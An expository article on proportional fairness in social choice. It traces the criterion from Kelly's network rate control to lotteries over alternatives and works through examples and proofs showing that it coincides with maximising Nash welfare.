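# Proportional fairness in social choice and its equivalence with maximising Nash welfare

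## What is being chosen, and where did the idea come from?

Proportional fairness is a criterion for collective decisions whose outcome can be a mixture of options. It began in the engineering of communication networks and now belongs to social choice theory, the study of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. A mixture is proportionally fair if, in a switch to any other mixture, the percentage gains in some people's utilities add up to no more than the percentage losses in others'. The proportionally fair mixtures are also the ones that maximise the product of everyone's utilities, which economists call Nash welfare.

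### Lotteries and utilities

A group of n voters faces m alternatives and chooses a lottery x, which is a list of non-negative shares, one for each alternative, that sum to 1. The share x(a) can be the probability that alternative a wins, the fraction of a budget that project a receives, or the fraction of a common room's hours given to use a. The mathematics is the same in each case, but the results differ for the voters. If a library has a 30% chance of winning the whole budget, its supporters end up with everything or nothing. If it receives 30% of the budget, they get something for certain, and a person who dislikes the gamble may accept the split.

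Each voter i attaches a utility u_i(a) of zero or more to each alternative. The voter's utility for a lottery is the share-weighted average, u_i(x) = Σ_a x(a)·u_i(a). A voter with utilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three alternatives gets 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/24 = 3/8 from a lottery with shares 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. This is expected utility when the shares are probabilities, but using it for budgets requires that the last euro spent on a project does as much good as the first, which is false for a bridge that can't be built with half the money. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2024), which supplies much of the modern theory, uses this model and mentions both the budget and the time interpretations.

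### Three rules for choosing

Suppose ten voters must split a budget between a park and a library. Seven care only about the park and three only about the library, so each has utility 1 for one alternative and 0 for the other. If p is the park's share, seven voters have utility p and three have 1 − p.

The utilitarian rule selects the lottery with the largest sum of utilities. Here the sum is 7p + 3(1 − p), so the park gets the whole budget. The egalitarian rule selects the lottery that makes the smallest utility as large as possible, which means p = 1/2, even if the park had seven hundred supporters. The Nash rule selects the lottery with the largest product of utilities, p⁷(1 − p)³. The product peaks where 7/p = 3/(1 − p), at p = 0.7, so each camp controls a share of the budget equal to its share of the voters. Strictly, Nash welfare is the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product,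 but taking the root does not change how lotteries rank. The product comes from John Nash, who proved in 1950 that when two people bargain over the gains from a deal, maximising the product of their gains is the only solution that meets four simple requirements. One of these is that the units of each person's utility make no difference.

That last requirement matters a good deal in voting, because nobody knows how to compare one voter's units with another's. If we multiply the three library voters' utilities by 100, the utilitarian rule gives everything to the library. The egalitarian rule gives about 99% to the park, since a 1% share for the library is enough to bring its supporters level with everyone else. The Nash rule still gives 70% to the park and 30% to the library, because the rescaling multiplies the product of utilities by the same constant for every lottery.

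The Nash rule needs no common unit of utility, but it does need an agreed meaning for zero utility. If the library voters had utility 1 for the park and 2 for the library, instead of 0 and 1, the rule would maximise p⁷(2 − p)³ and spend the whole budget on the park. A voter who gets some benefit from every alternative therefore has a weaker claim under the rule than a voter who benefits from only one of them.

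### Kelly's problem

The engineering question was how a network should share its capacity among what engineers call elastic traffic: file transfers and the like, which can run at any speed the network allows. Each transfer, or flow, follows a route made of links, and the rates of all flows on a link cannot add up to more than the link's capacity. The classical answer was max–min fairness, which raises the smallest rate as far as it will go, then the next smallest, and so on. In the 1990s Frank Kelly, a mathematician at Cambridge, proposed something else. Kelly called a feasible set of rates x proportionally fair if, for every other feasible set of rates y,

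Σ_r (y_r − x_r)/x_r ≤ 0,

where r runs over the flows. Each term is the percentage by which one flow's rate would change, so the condition is that the percentage changes sum to zero or less.

Many later writers, including Ebadian and colleagues, cite *Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) for the definition. The journal received that paper in May 1997, but the criterion is slightly older. It appears in *Charging and rate control for elastic traffic*, a five-page paper that Kelly published alone in 1997, and *Bandwidth sharing*, by the network researchers Laurent Massoulié and James Roberts, credits that paper with introducing it. *Fairness in Network Optimal Flow Control* (Mazumdar, Mason and Douligeris, 1991) had already applied Nash's product to networks, proposing that a network maximise the product of its users' performance measures and defending this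 with Nash's axioms. Kelly added the percentage test and a system of prices, and the prices turned out to matter more to engineers.

### Two links and three flows

The standard example has two links, each with capacity 1. One long flow uses both links, and each link also carries one short flow of its own. If the long flow runs at rate t, each short flow can run at up to 1 − t.

| Objective | Long flow | Each short flow | Total |
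|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total rate | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Proportional fairness | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| Smallest potential delay | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| Max–min fairness | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

The second row comes from maximising the sum of the logarithms of the rates, log t + 2·log(1 − t). The slope is zero where 1/t = 2/(1 − t), so t = 1/3. Massoulié and Roberts (2000) calculate in *Bandwidth sharing and admission control for elastic traffic* that with L links in a row instead of two, the long flow gets 1/(L + 1) and each short flow gets L/(L + 1).

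The rates (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) pass Kelly's test, because moving to any other feasible allocation gives percentage changes that sum to zero or less. Moving to the rates with the largest total, (0, 1, 1), reduces the long flow's rate by 100% and raises each short flow's by 50%, so the sum is −1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 0. Moving to equal rates, (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), raises the long flow's rate by 50% and reduces each short flow's by 25%, which also sums to 0. The sum is zero for every allocation that fills both links, because changing the long flow's rate by d changes each short flow's rate by −d, and the proportional changes are then 3d, −3d/2 and −3d/2. Any allocation that leaves capacity idle gives a negative sum. Equal rates fail the test, because moving from them to (0, 1, 1) gives changes of −100%, +100% and +100%, which sum to +100%.

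The argument for giving the long flow a smaller rate is that it uses capacity on two links at once. At a rate of 1/3 it uses 2/3 of a unit of capacity in total, the same as each short flow. In this network, proportional fairness equalises the total capacity each flow uses, whereas max–min fairness equalises the flows' rates regardless of how much capacity they take up.

The third row of the table is a compromise that Massoulié and Roberts proposed, which minimises the sum of 1/rate, roughly the total time the flows would need to send files of equal size. *Fairness*, Virtamo's lecture notes on telephone and data traffic, puts all four objectives in one family, in which the aim is to maximise the sum of x^(1−α)/(1−α) over the flows, where x is a flow's rate. Setting α = 0 gives the largest total, α = 1 (where the formula has to become a logarithm) gives proportional fairness, and α = 2 gives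 the smallest delay. Max–min fairness is the limit as α grows without bound. The long flow's rate is 0 at α = 0 and 1/3 at α = 1, and it approaches 1/2 as α grows. The formula doesn't single out α = 1 as the fair value, so the case for it has to rest on other arguments, and Kelly's was based on prices.

### What the prices and the logarithm do

In Kelly's scheme, the network does not observe each user r's utility function, U_r. The user reports only a payment per unit of time, w_r, and the network picks the rates x_r that maximise Σ_r w_r·log x_r. Kelly's later review, *Mathematical modelling of the Internet*, shows that this amounts to charging a price per unit of flow on every link, so that a user who faces a total price λ along the route receives the rate w_r/λ. A user who takes λ as given and maximises utility net of payment, U_r(w_r/λ) − w_r, chooses the payment at which marginal utility,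 U_r′(x_r), equals λ. Since λ = w_r/x_r, which is also the slope of w_r·log x_r, the logarithmic terms have the same slopes at the optimum as the users' true utility functions. The rates that maximise the weighted sum of logarithms therefore also maximise the sum of users' utilities.

In the two-link example with every payment equal to 1, the price of each link is 3/2 per unit. A payment of 1 therefore buys 2/3 of a unit for a short flow, which uses one link. The long flow uses both links, so its price is 3 per unit and the same payment buys 1/3 of a unit.

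Kelly's argument works for any smooth utility function with diminishing returns, not just a logarithmic one, provided that users choose their own payments and ignore their own effect on the price. Kelly thinks this is reasonable when there are many users. Massoulié and Roberts mention a more literal reading, in which each route has a logarithmic utility. The two readings lead to the same rates when all payments are equal. Kelly's reading justifies those rates as efficient given what people are willing to pay, while the literal reading relies on an assumption about how quickly extra bandwidth loses its value.

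The payments also act as weights. If the long flow paid 2 and the short flows paid 1 each, the long flow would get a rate of 1/2, so the equal-rates allocation is proportionally fair for those weights. Kelly points out that in the review's model every allocation is proportionally fair for some choice of weights. The criterion is therefore a meaningful standard of fairness only once the weights are fixed. In voting, the natural choice is to give each person equal weight.

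Proportional fairness appealed to engineers because no central office has to compute the allocation. Kelly and colleagues proved that if each source raises its rate steadily and cuts it in proportion to the congestion signals it receives, the rates settle at the proportionally fair point. TCP, which controlled congestion on the Internet, only resembles this scheme. In Kelly's model of TCP, users behave as though their utility were an arctangent function of their rate, and connections with longer round-trip times get lower rates.

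### From rates to votes

The criterion carries over to social choice by replacing rates with utilities. A lottery x is proportionally fair if, for every other lottery y, Σ_i (u_i(y) − u_i(x))/u_i(x) ≤ 0, where i runs over the voters. Ebadian and colleagues write the same condition as a requirement that the average of the ratios u_i(y)/u_i(x) be at most 1 for every y, and they use the largest such average to score lotteries that fall short. They describe the adaptation as easy and note that Fain and colleagues pointed out the connection in 2016, in work on how citizens might divide a public budget.

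The two-link network can be read directly as an election. If the long flow runs alone for a fraction t of the time and both short flows run together for the rest, the average rates are t, 1 − t and 1 − t. These are also the expected utilities of three voters under a lottery between two alternatives, where one voter wants the first and two want the second. The short flows share no link, so they can run together without slowing each other, just as two supporters of the same park can both enjoy it. The proportionally fair lottery gives the lone voter's alternative probability 1/3 and the pair's alternative 2/3, by the same calculation that gave the park 70%.

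Kelly's percentages are percentages of bandwidth, which an engineer can measure, but in voting they are percentages of utility, which voters must report or somebody must infer. Massoulié and Roberts's objection to the criterion also loses its force in a single vote, because the list of voters is fixed. They argued that fairness among a fixed set of flows is the wrong goal, since transfers in real networks begin and end at random. Slow transfers accumulate, so in their row of links the average number of unfinished long transfers grows in proportion to the number of links under proportional fairness, but only about as fast as the logarithm of that number under max–min fairness. They concluded that max–min fairness is the better objective under random traffic, though proportional fairness is better when the flows are fixed.

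### Other uses of the name

In clustering, where the task is to place k centres among n data points, "proportional fairness" usually means that there is no possible new centre that at least n/k points would all be closer to than to their current centres. Unlike Kelly's condition, this doesn't involve an average of percentage gains. In fair division, which studies how to divide goods such as cakes and estates, "proportionality" means that each of n people receives at least 1/n of what they think the whole is worth. This is much weaker than Kelly's condition. In the example of the park and the library, a split of 90% to 10% satisfies it, since each library voter gets a tenth of the best possible utility. The proportionally fair split gives them three times as much.

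## What does proportional fairness measure?

Kelly's condition divides lotteries into those that pass and those that fail, with no distinction between a near miss and a disaster. The score that Ebadian and colleagues use makes the distinction. The PF value of a lottery x is

PF(x) = max over y of (1/n) Σ_i u_i(y)/u_i(x),

where y ranges over all lotteries and i over the n voters. Each ratio is the factor by which voter i's utility would change if the group moved from x to y, so 2 means that it doubles and 1/2 that it halves. The PF value is the average of these factors under whichever move makes the average largest. If it is 1.2, some other lottery would raise the voters' utilities by 20% on average, and no lottery would raise them by more.

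Each of Kelly's percentage changes equals the ratio u_i(y)/u_i(x) minus 1, so their sum is zero or less for every y exactly when no average ratio exceeds 1. The PF value is at least 1, because y can equal x, which gives every voter a ratio of 1. A lottery is therefore proportionally fair exactly when its PF value is 1.

### Why only single alternatives need checking

There are infinitely many lotteries y to try, but the calculation needs only m numbers. For each alternative a, let

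s(a) = (1/n) Σ_i u_i(a)/u_i(x)

be the score of a at x, the average ratio if the group moved from x to a alone. Since utilities for lotteries are share-weighted averages, the average ratio for y is the share-weighted average of the alternatives' scores. A weighted average can't be larger than the largest number in it. The best y puts everything on an alternative with the highest score, and the PF value is that score.

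The average of the scores, weighted by x's own shares, is the average ratio for staying at x, which is 1. So if no score is above 1, every alternative with a positive share in x must have a score of exactly 1, because a lower score would pull the average below 1. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026) include this equality in their definition in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*. The equality is useful for checking hand calculations.

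### A voter left with nothing

The ratios need a convention for voters who get zero utility from x. Cookson and colleagues set a positive number divided by zero to infinity, and 0/0 to 1 because a voter with zero utility in both cases sees no change. They also assume that every voter gives positive utility to at least one alternative, since other voters have no stake in the choice. The PF value is then infinite whenever x gives some voter zero utility, because some alternative would give that voter positive utility. Comparing x with single alternatives is still enough, since a lottery gives a voter positive utility only if at least one of its alternatives does.

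Ebadian and colleagues regard the measure as one of fairness partly because a lottery with a modest PF value can't leave any voter with zero utility. If the PF value is α, no voter's ratio can exceed αn, so every voter gets at least 1/(αn) of the utility of their favourite alternative.

The infinite penalty doesn't suit every decision. Moulin (2002), in *Cardinal Welfarism*, compares people who share a radio and each like one station with five sinking boats, only one of which can be rescued. In both cases, the proportionally fair lottery picks each option with a probability proportional to the number of people it benefits. Choosing the option that benefits the most people with certainty leaves everyone else with no chance, so its PF value is infinite. Moulin finds proportional shares sensible for the radio, but thinks nobody would hesitate to save the fullest boat.

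### Three voters and three alternatives

Suppose three voters share a room and must divide its hours among table tennis (a), quiet reading (b) and background music (c). Voters 1 and 2 have utilities 1, 0 and 0.6 for a, b and c, and voter 3 has utilities 0, 1 and 0.6.

| Lottery (shares of a, b, c) | Utility of voters 1 and 2 | Utility of voter 3 | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | PF value |
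|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on a (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Uniform (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 8/15 | 8/15 | 5/4 | 5/8 | 9/8 | 5/4 |
| Random dictatorship (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 6/5 | 6/5 |
| All on c (0, 0, 1) | 3/5 | 3/5 | 10/9 | 5/9 | 1 | 10/9 |
| Proportionally fair (1/6, 0, 5/6) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

The utilitarian rule puts everything on a, because its utilities sum to 2, compared with 1 for b and 1.8 for c. Voter 3 then gets nothing, so the PF value is infinite. The PF value falls steeply once voter 3 gets something. With 99% on a and 1% on b, voter 3 has a utility of 0.01, and the score of b is (1/0.01)/3, or about 33.

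The uniform lottery gives each voter utility 1.6/3 = 8/15. Moving to a would multiply the utilities of voters 1 and 2 by 15/8 and reduce voter 3's to zero, so the score of a is (15/8 + 15/8 + 0)/3 = 5/4, the highest of the three.

Random dictatorship draws a voter at random and picks that voter's favourite alternative, which here gives shares of 2/3 to a and 1/3 to b. Moving to a would multiply the utilities of voters 1 and 2 by 3/2 each, and moving to b would multiply voter 3's by 3, so both alternatives score 1. The lottery does worse against c, which no voter ranks first. Moving to c would lower the utilities of voters 1 and 2 by 10% each (from 2/3 to 0.6) and raise voter 3's by 80% (from 1/3 to 0.6), an average gain of 20%.

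Putting everything on c is the egalitarian choice, since no lottery gives both sides more than 0.6. The score of a is then (1/0.6 + 1/0.6 + 0)/3 = 10/9. The two voters who want table tennis could together gain more, in percentage terms, than the one who wants quiet would lose.

The lottery (1/6, 0, 5/6) removes that objection by giving table tennis a sixth of the hours. These shares maximise the product of the three voters' utilities, so no alternative scores above 1. Compared with random dictatorship, the lottery leaves voters 1 and 2 equally well off and raises voter 3's utility from 1/3 to 1/2.

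### What the average of ratios counts

At a lottery x, an extra unit of utility for voter i adds 1/u_i(x) to the sum of ratios, so the same absolute gain counts for more when the voter has less utility. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as a rise from 1 to 2. Under random dictatorship, an additional 0.1 is a 30% gain for voter 3 and a 15% gain for voter 1.

The measure also depends on how many voters could gain. If k of the n voters could all multiply their utilities by a factor g, they contribute kg/n to the average, whatever happens to everyone else. With three voters, then, no switch from a proportionally fair lottery can more than triple one voter's utility or raise two voters' utilities by more than 50% each. The measure's guarantees to groups come from this limit. The uniform lottery is not proportionally fair because voters 1 and 2 could both gain 87.5%, more than the 50% allowed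 for two voters out of three.

The average ratio treats losses and gains asymmetrically, because a voter can lose at most 100% but a voter who starts with little can gain by an unlimited percentage. Moving from c to a takes everything from voter 3, a loss of 100%, and raises voters 1 and 2 by 67% each, so the average ratio is above 1. But the average ratio for moving back from a to c is infinite, because voter 3 starts with nothing. An average ratio above 1 from x to y is therefore an objection to x, but it doesn't show that y is the better lottery. For any two lotteries that give the voters different utilities, the average ratio exceeds 1 in at least one direction, because the average of some positive numbers times the average of their reciprocals is never less than 1. A proportionally fair lottery faces no objection from any other lottery, so it provides an objection to every lottery that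 gives the voters different utilities from its own.

PF values are comparable only for the same set of voters. If three people who don't care what the room is used for joined the vote, each with a utility of 1 for everything, their ratios would always be 1. The uniform lottery's value would drop from 5/4 to 9/8, even though nothing would have changed for the original three. A value of 1 would stay at 1, so the newcomers would not change which lotteries are proportionally fair.

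### Changing the units

Neither the Nash rule's choice nor the PF value of any lottery depends on the units used for each voter's utility. If we multiply all of voter 3's utilities by 100, voter 3's utility under random dictatorship rises from 1/3 to 33.3 and their utility from c rises from 0.6 to 60, but the ratio between them is still 1.8.

A rule that adds up utilities has no such protection. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) describes the extreme case in the division of goods, where a participant who reports the highest utility for every item receives all of them. The usual remedy is to normalise utilities, but the winner can depend on how this is done. Suppose three voters like only alternative a, and four like b and c equally. If every voter's highest utility is 1, b and c total 4 each and a totals 3, so b or c wins. If every voter's utilities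 sum to 1, the four voters give b and c 1/2 each, so b and c total 2 each and a wins with 3. The proportionally fair lotteries are the same in both cases, with 3/7 on a and 4/7 split in any way between b and c.

The invariance also protects against some kinds of misreporting. Moulin notes that a participant gains by overstating the intensity of a preference under the utilitarian rule and by understating it under the egalitarian rule, but that neither works under the Nash rule. He calls this a considerable advantage where utilities measure subjective tastes. However, the Nash rule also ignores real differences in intensity. If voter 3 needs quiet because of an illness and the others only want to play a game, the utilities 0, 1 and 0.6 lead to the same lottery as they would if voter 3's preference were mild.

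### Changing the zero

Adding a constant has quite a different effect. Suppose we raise all of voter 3's utilities by 1, from 0, 1 and 0.6 to 1, 2 and 1.6. Voter 3 still makes the same choices. In particular, voter 3 is still indifferent between c for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of b and a 40% chance of a, since the gamble is worth 0.6 on the old numbers and 1.6 on the new ones. Yet with everything on a, each voter now has a utility of 1, and the scores are

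- a: (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1
- b: (0 + 0 + 2)/3 = 2/3
- c: (0.6 + 0.6 + 1.6)/3 = 14/15.

No score exceeds 1, so the lottery that had an infinite PF value is now the proportionally fair one. Adding a smaller constant t to voter 3's utilities raises the proportionally fair share of a from 1/6 to 1/6 + 10t/9. At t = 0.75 the share reaches 1, and the music gets no hours.

This is a serious objection, because a person's choices between gambles don't determine the unit or the zero of their utility scale. The PF value doesn't depend on the arbitrary unit, but it depends heavily on the equally arbitrary zero. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, considers rankings of utility lists that treat people alike, respect unanimity, ignore people whose utility is unaffected and never oppose a transfer that reduces inequality. Under mild technical assumptions, the sum of utilities gives the only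 such ranking that doesn't depend on each person's zero, and the product gives the only one that doesn't depend on each person's unit, so no ranking in this class is independent of both.

Moulin considers where to put a facility on a street of length 1 when everyone wants it close to home. Suppose two people live at one end and one lives in the middle. If each person's utility is 1 minus their distance to the facility, the product of utilities is largest with the facility at the pair's end. If we instead set each person's utility to zero at their worst location, the person in the middle has a utility of 1/2 minus the distance, and the product is largest a third of the way along the street from the pair's end. The sum of utilities is largest at the pair's end under both conventions.

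Voters might also try to manipulate their zero points because, as Moulin points out, a voter always benefits from raising their own zero under the Nash rule. If voter 3 could raise theirs to 0.15, their utilities would become −0.15, 0.85 and 0.45. All the hours would then go to c, and voter 3's utility on the original scale would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. The model forbids this particular claim because utilities cannot be negative, but somebody still has to judge whether table tennis is worth nothing to voter 3 or is worse than nothing.

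### Where a zero could come from

One reply is that many problems have a meaningful zero. In Nash's bargaining problem it is the disagreement point, which *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) describes as the payoffs the two players get if they fail to reach an agreement. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, extend the idea to a whole society by assuming a distinguished alternative, the origin, which is one of the worst states for everyone. For a public budget, the natural choice of zero is building nothing, and a voter's utility for a project is then the benefit it adds. This seems to me the most defensible reading for budgets, but it helps less when the shares are probabilities, because a club that has to elect one of three candidates has no obvious equivalent of building nothing.

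The other common reply is to set each voter's zero at their worst alternative. Cookson and colleagues do this in defining individual fair share, which guarantees each of n voters at least 1/n of the way from their worst outcome to their best. With utilities of 1, 2 and 1.6, voter 3 is entitled to 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, so putting everything on a fails because it gives them only 1. Without the shift, voter 3 would be entitled to 1/n of their highest utility, here 2/3, and the same lottery would pass. Subtracting the minimum turns 1, 2 and 1.6 back into 0, 1 and 0.6 and restores the lottery (1/6, 0, 5/6).

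But the zero then depends on the list of alternatives. Suppose voter 3 has utilities 1, 2 and 1.6, and somebody proposes a fourth use of the room, d, that is worth 0 to all three voters. Voter 3's worst outcome is now d, so nothing is subtracted from voter 3's utilities, and the proportionally fair lottery puts all its probability on a. Voter 3 loses all of the music, which had five-sixths of the hours before d was proposed, even though d itself gets no hours.

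*Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) uses a different baseline and measures each agent's gain over their average utility across all the options. Adding a constant to someone's utilities raises their baseline by the same amount, so the zero of the utility scale doesn't affect the outcome, and neither does the unit. In the three-voter example every baseline is 8/15, and the product of the gains is largest at (1/54, 0, 53/54), with almost all the hours going to music. This baseline fails in the example with seven park supporters and three library supporters, where everyone's baseline is 1/2. No split of the budget gives both camps more than half, and only the equal split leaves neither camp below its baseline, however many supporters each camp has.

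## Why is a lottery proportionally fair exactly when it maximises Nash welfare?

In the example of the shared room, the lottery with a sixth of the hours for table tennis and the rest for music has a PF value of 1, and it also has the largest product of utilities. The two properties always go together, provided that:

- a voter's utility for a lottery is the share-weighted average of their utilities for the alternatives;
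- the group can choose any lottery over the alternatives;
- every voter has a utility of zero or more for each alternative, and more than zero for at least one.

Under these assumptions, a lottery x is proportionally fair if and only if no lottery has higher Nash welfare than x. The two directions have separate proofs, and only one requires that alternatives can be mixed.

### From the largest product to proportional fairness

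Let x be a lottery that maximises Nash welfare. Every voter values something, so the uniform lottery gives every voter positive utility, and its product of utilities is positive. The product for x is at least as large, so x also gives every voter positive utility.

Now pick any other lottery y and move a small fraction t of the way towards it. The mixture (1 − t)x + ty is itself a lottery, and it gives voter i a utility of u_i(x) + t·(u_i(y) − u_i(x)). The product of the utilities is largest where the sum of their logarithms is largest, so we can work with the sum. The slope of log u is 1/u, so at the start of the move the sum changes at the rate

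Σ_i (u_i(y) − u_i(x))/u_i(x).

This is the sum of percentage changes in Kelly's test. If it were positive, a short enough step from x towards y would increase the product, which is impossible because x maximises it. The sum is therefore zero or less for every y, so x is proportionally fair.

The proof shows that a small enough step from x towards y raises Nash welfare, but moving all the way to y can lower it. Suppose the room is used only for music, so the product of utilities is 0.216. Switching entirely to table tennis would change the utilities by percentages that add up to +33%, but it would reduce the product to zero. Giving table tennis only a few hours does increase the product, which peaks at 0.222 when table tennis has a sixth of the hours. So when x fails Kelly's test against y, some mixture of x and y has higher Nash welfare than x, but y itself may have much lower Nash welfare.

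### From proportional fairness to the largest product

Now suppose that x is proportionally fair. Its PF value is finite, so every voter gets positive utility from it. For any lottery y, let r_i = u_i(y)/u_i(x) be the factor by which voter i's utility changes when x is replaced by y. Nash welfare is the n-th root of the product of utilities, so it changes by the geometric mean of these factors, (r_1·r_2·…·r_n)^(1/n).

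The geometric mean of a list of non-negative numbers is never larger than their ordinary average, and the two are equal only if all the numbers are the same. For example, the numbers 1/2 and 3/2 have an average of 1 but a geometric mean of about 0.87, which is why an investment that loses 50% and then gains 50% ends up 25% down. Therefore

NW(y)/NW(x) = (r_1·r_2·…·r_n)^(1/n) ≤ (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n)/n ≤ 1.

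The last step is the definition of proportional fairness. No lottery y has higher Nash welfare than x, which completes the proof.

Cookson and colleagues reach the same conclusion using the inequality log r ≤ r − 1, so the sum of the logarithms of the factors is at most the sum of the percentage changes, which is zero or less.

### Units in which everyone is equal

If we rescale each voter's utilities so that x gives them exactly 1, the average ratio for a move to y becomes the voters' average utility from y. So x is proportionally fair exactly when no lottery has a higher total utility in these units.

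In the shared room, this means multiplying the utilities of voters 1 and 2 by 3/2 and those of voter 3 by 2. Table tennis and music then have total utilities of 3 each, and quiet reading has a total of 2, so no lottery has a total above 3. The proportionally fair lottery x reaches this total and gives everyone a utility of 1. No lottery can raise the smallest utility above 1, because its total would then exceed 3, so x also satisfies the egalitarian rule.

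A single outcome satisfies two rules that usually conflict, but this isn't a strong argument for proportional fairness, because the units in which it satisfies both come from x. Someone who thinks the voters' original units were comparable has no reason to switch to these, and in the original units the utilitarian rule would give all the hours to table tennis.

### Existence and uniqueness

The theorem implies that a proportionally fair lottery exists. The definition alone doesn't make this obvious, because it requires the lottery to pass a test against every other lottery. The product of utilities varies continuously with the shares, and the set of lotteries is closed and bounded, so some lottery maximises the product. By the theorem, that lottery is proportionally fair.

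Any two proportionally fair lotteries x and y give each voter the same utility. Both maximise Nash welfare, so the geometric mean of the ratios r_i = u_i(y)/u_i(x) is 1. Their average is at most 1 because x is proportionally fair. The average can't be below the geometric mean, so the two means are equal. This happens only if all the ratios are the same, so each is 1.

More than one lottery can be proportionally fair. Suppose two voters have utilities of (1, 0) for alternative a, (0, 1) for b and (1/2, 1/2) for c, with voter 1's utility first in each pair. Putting everything on c gives each voter 1/2, and so does splitting the shares equally between a and b. Both lotteries are proportionally fair. If the shares are probabilities, the equal split leaves one voter with utility 1 and the other with 0, while c gives both 1/2 for certain. The theory treats the two lotteries as equivalent, so a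 group that dislikes gambling needs some other reason to choose c.

A proportionally fair lottery is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other lottery is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one. Any such lottery would have higher Nash welfare, but the proportionally fair lottery already maximises it.

### How far from the best?

The chain of inequalities above also works for lotteries that are not proportionally fair. If the PF value of x is α, the average ratio for any move is at most α, so no lottery has a Nash welfare more than α times that of x. Ebadian and colleagues use this to turn guarantees about the PF value into guarantees about Nash welfare. The table gives this bound for the five lotteries for the shared room.

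| Lottery (shares of a, b, c) | Product of utilities | Nash welfare | Best Nash welfare divided by this one | PF value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on a (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Uniform (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.152 | 0.533 | 1.136 | 1.25 |
| Random dictatorship (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 0.148 | 0.529 | 1.145 | 1.2 |
| All on c (0, 0, 1) | 0.216 | 0.6 | 1.010 | 1.111 |
| Proportionally fair (1/6, 0, 5/6) | 0.222 | 0.606 | 1 | 1 |

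The number in the fourth column is never larger than the PF value, as the bound requires. The bound is useful when the best lottery is unknown. We can calculate the PF value of random dictatorship from only three scores, and it implies that no lottery has a Nash welfare above 0.529 × 1.2 = 0.635. The true maximum is 0.606.

The two measures rank the lotteries differently. The uniform lottery has slightly higher Nash welfare than random dictatorship, but a worse PF value. The theorem implies only that the measures agree on which lotteries are best.

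The bound can't be improved in general. If one alternative gives every voter a utility of 1 and another gives every voter 1/2, the lottery that puts everything on the second has a PF value of 2 and exactly half the maximum Nash welfare. The bound is less tight when a move would help some voters a lot and hurt others. Giving all the hours to music leaves Nash welfare only 1% below its maximum, but the PF value is 11% above 1. A bound in the opposite direction, from nearly maximal Nash welfare to a small PF value, therefore has to be looser.

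### Solving the example by hand

A lottery therefore maximises the product if every alternative it uses scores exactly 1 and every other alternative scores at most 1, so there is no need to compare it with other lotteries.

In the shared room, let U be the utility of voters 1 and 2 and V the utility of voter 3. The scores are

- a: (1/U + 1/U + 0)/3 = 2/(3U)
- b: (0 + 0 + 1/V)/3 = 1/(3V)
- c: 0.6 times the sum of the scores of a and b,

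because each voter's utility for music is 0.6 times the sum of their utilities for the other two.

The best lottery must give music, c, a positive share. Without c, it would have to use both a and b, since otherwise somebody would get nothing. Then a and b would both score 1, and c would score 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is above the limit of 1. Since c has a positive share, its score is 1, so the scores of a and b add up to 1/0.6 = 5/3. They can't both be 1, so at most one of a and b has a positive share.

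That leaves three cases. If the lottery puts everything on c, the score of a is 10/9, which is too high. If it mixes b and c, the score of b is 1, so V = 1/3, which is impossible because voter 3 gets at least 0.6 from any such mixture. The lottery must therefore mix a and c. The score of a is then 1, so U = 2/3, and the score of b is 5/3 − 1 = 2/3, so V = 1/2. Voter 3 gets utility only from c, so 0.6 times the share of c equals 1/2. The share of c is 5/6 and the share of a is 1/6. The three voters' utilities are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2.

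The probabilities in a lottery that maximises Nash welfare aren't always simple fractions. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (Kroer and Peters, 2026) gives an example with four voters and three projects. Voter 1 likes only project 1, voter 2 likes projects 1 and 3, voter 3 likes projects 1 and 2, and voter 4 likes projects 2 and 3. Each voter has a utility of 1 for the projects they like and 0 for the rest.

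Projects 2 and 3 play the same role here. Swapping their shares in a proportionally fair lottery gives another proportionally fair lottery, and both must give voter 2 the same utility, so the two shares are equal. If each is s, project 1 has a share of 1 − 2s. Voter 1 has a utility of 1 − 2s, voters 2 and 3 have 1 − s each, and the score of project 1 is 1 when

1/(1 − 2s) + 2/(1 − s) = 4.

This simplifies to 8s² − 7s + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1/2 is s = (7 − √17)/16, or about 0.18. Project 1 gets about 64% of the budget. Since √17 is irrational, a calculation that outputs fractions can't give the shares exactly, but it can approximate them as closely as anyone likes.

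### Voters with unequal weights

Some groups want to give members different amounts of influence. Kroer and Peters mention donors who pool their money and vote on how to divide it between charities, where a donor's weight could be the amount they put in. Let the weights w_i be positive and add up to 1. The weighted Nash rule maximises the product of u_i(x)^(w_i), and the matching condition for proportional fairness is that

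Σ_i w_i·u_i(y)/u_i(x) ≤ 1

for every lottery y. Equal weights of 1/n give back the original definitions.

Both proofs carry over when voters have weights w_i. In one direction, each voter's logarithm is multiplied by w_i, so the slope is the weighted sum of the percentage changes. The other direction uses the fact that the weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted average. Lecture slides on Internet congestion control from Princeton University state the condition for networks as proportional fairness "per unit charge", where the weights correspond to the payments in Kelly's pricing scheme.

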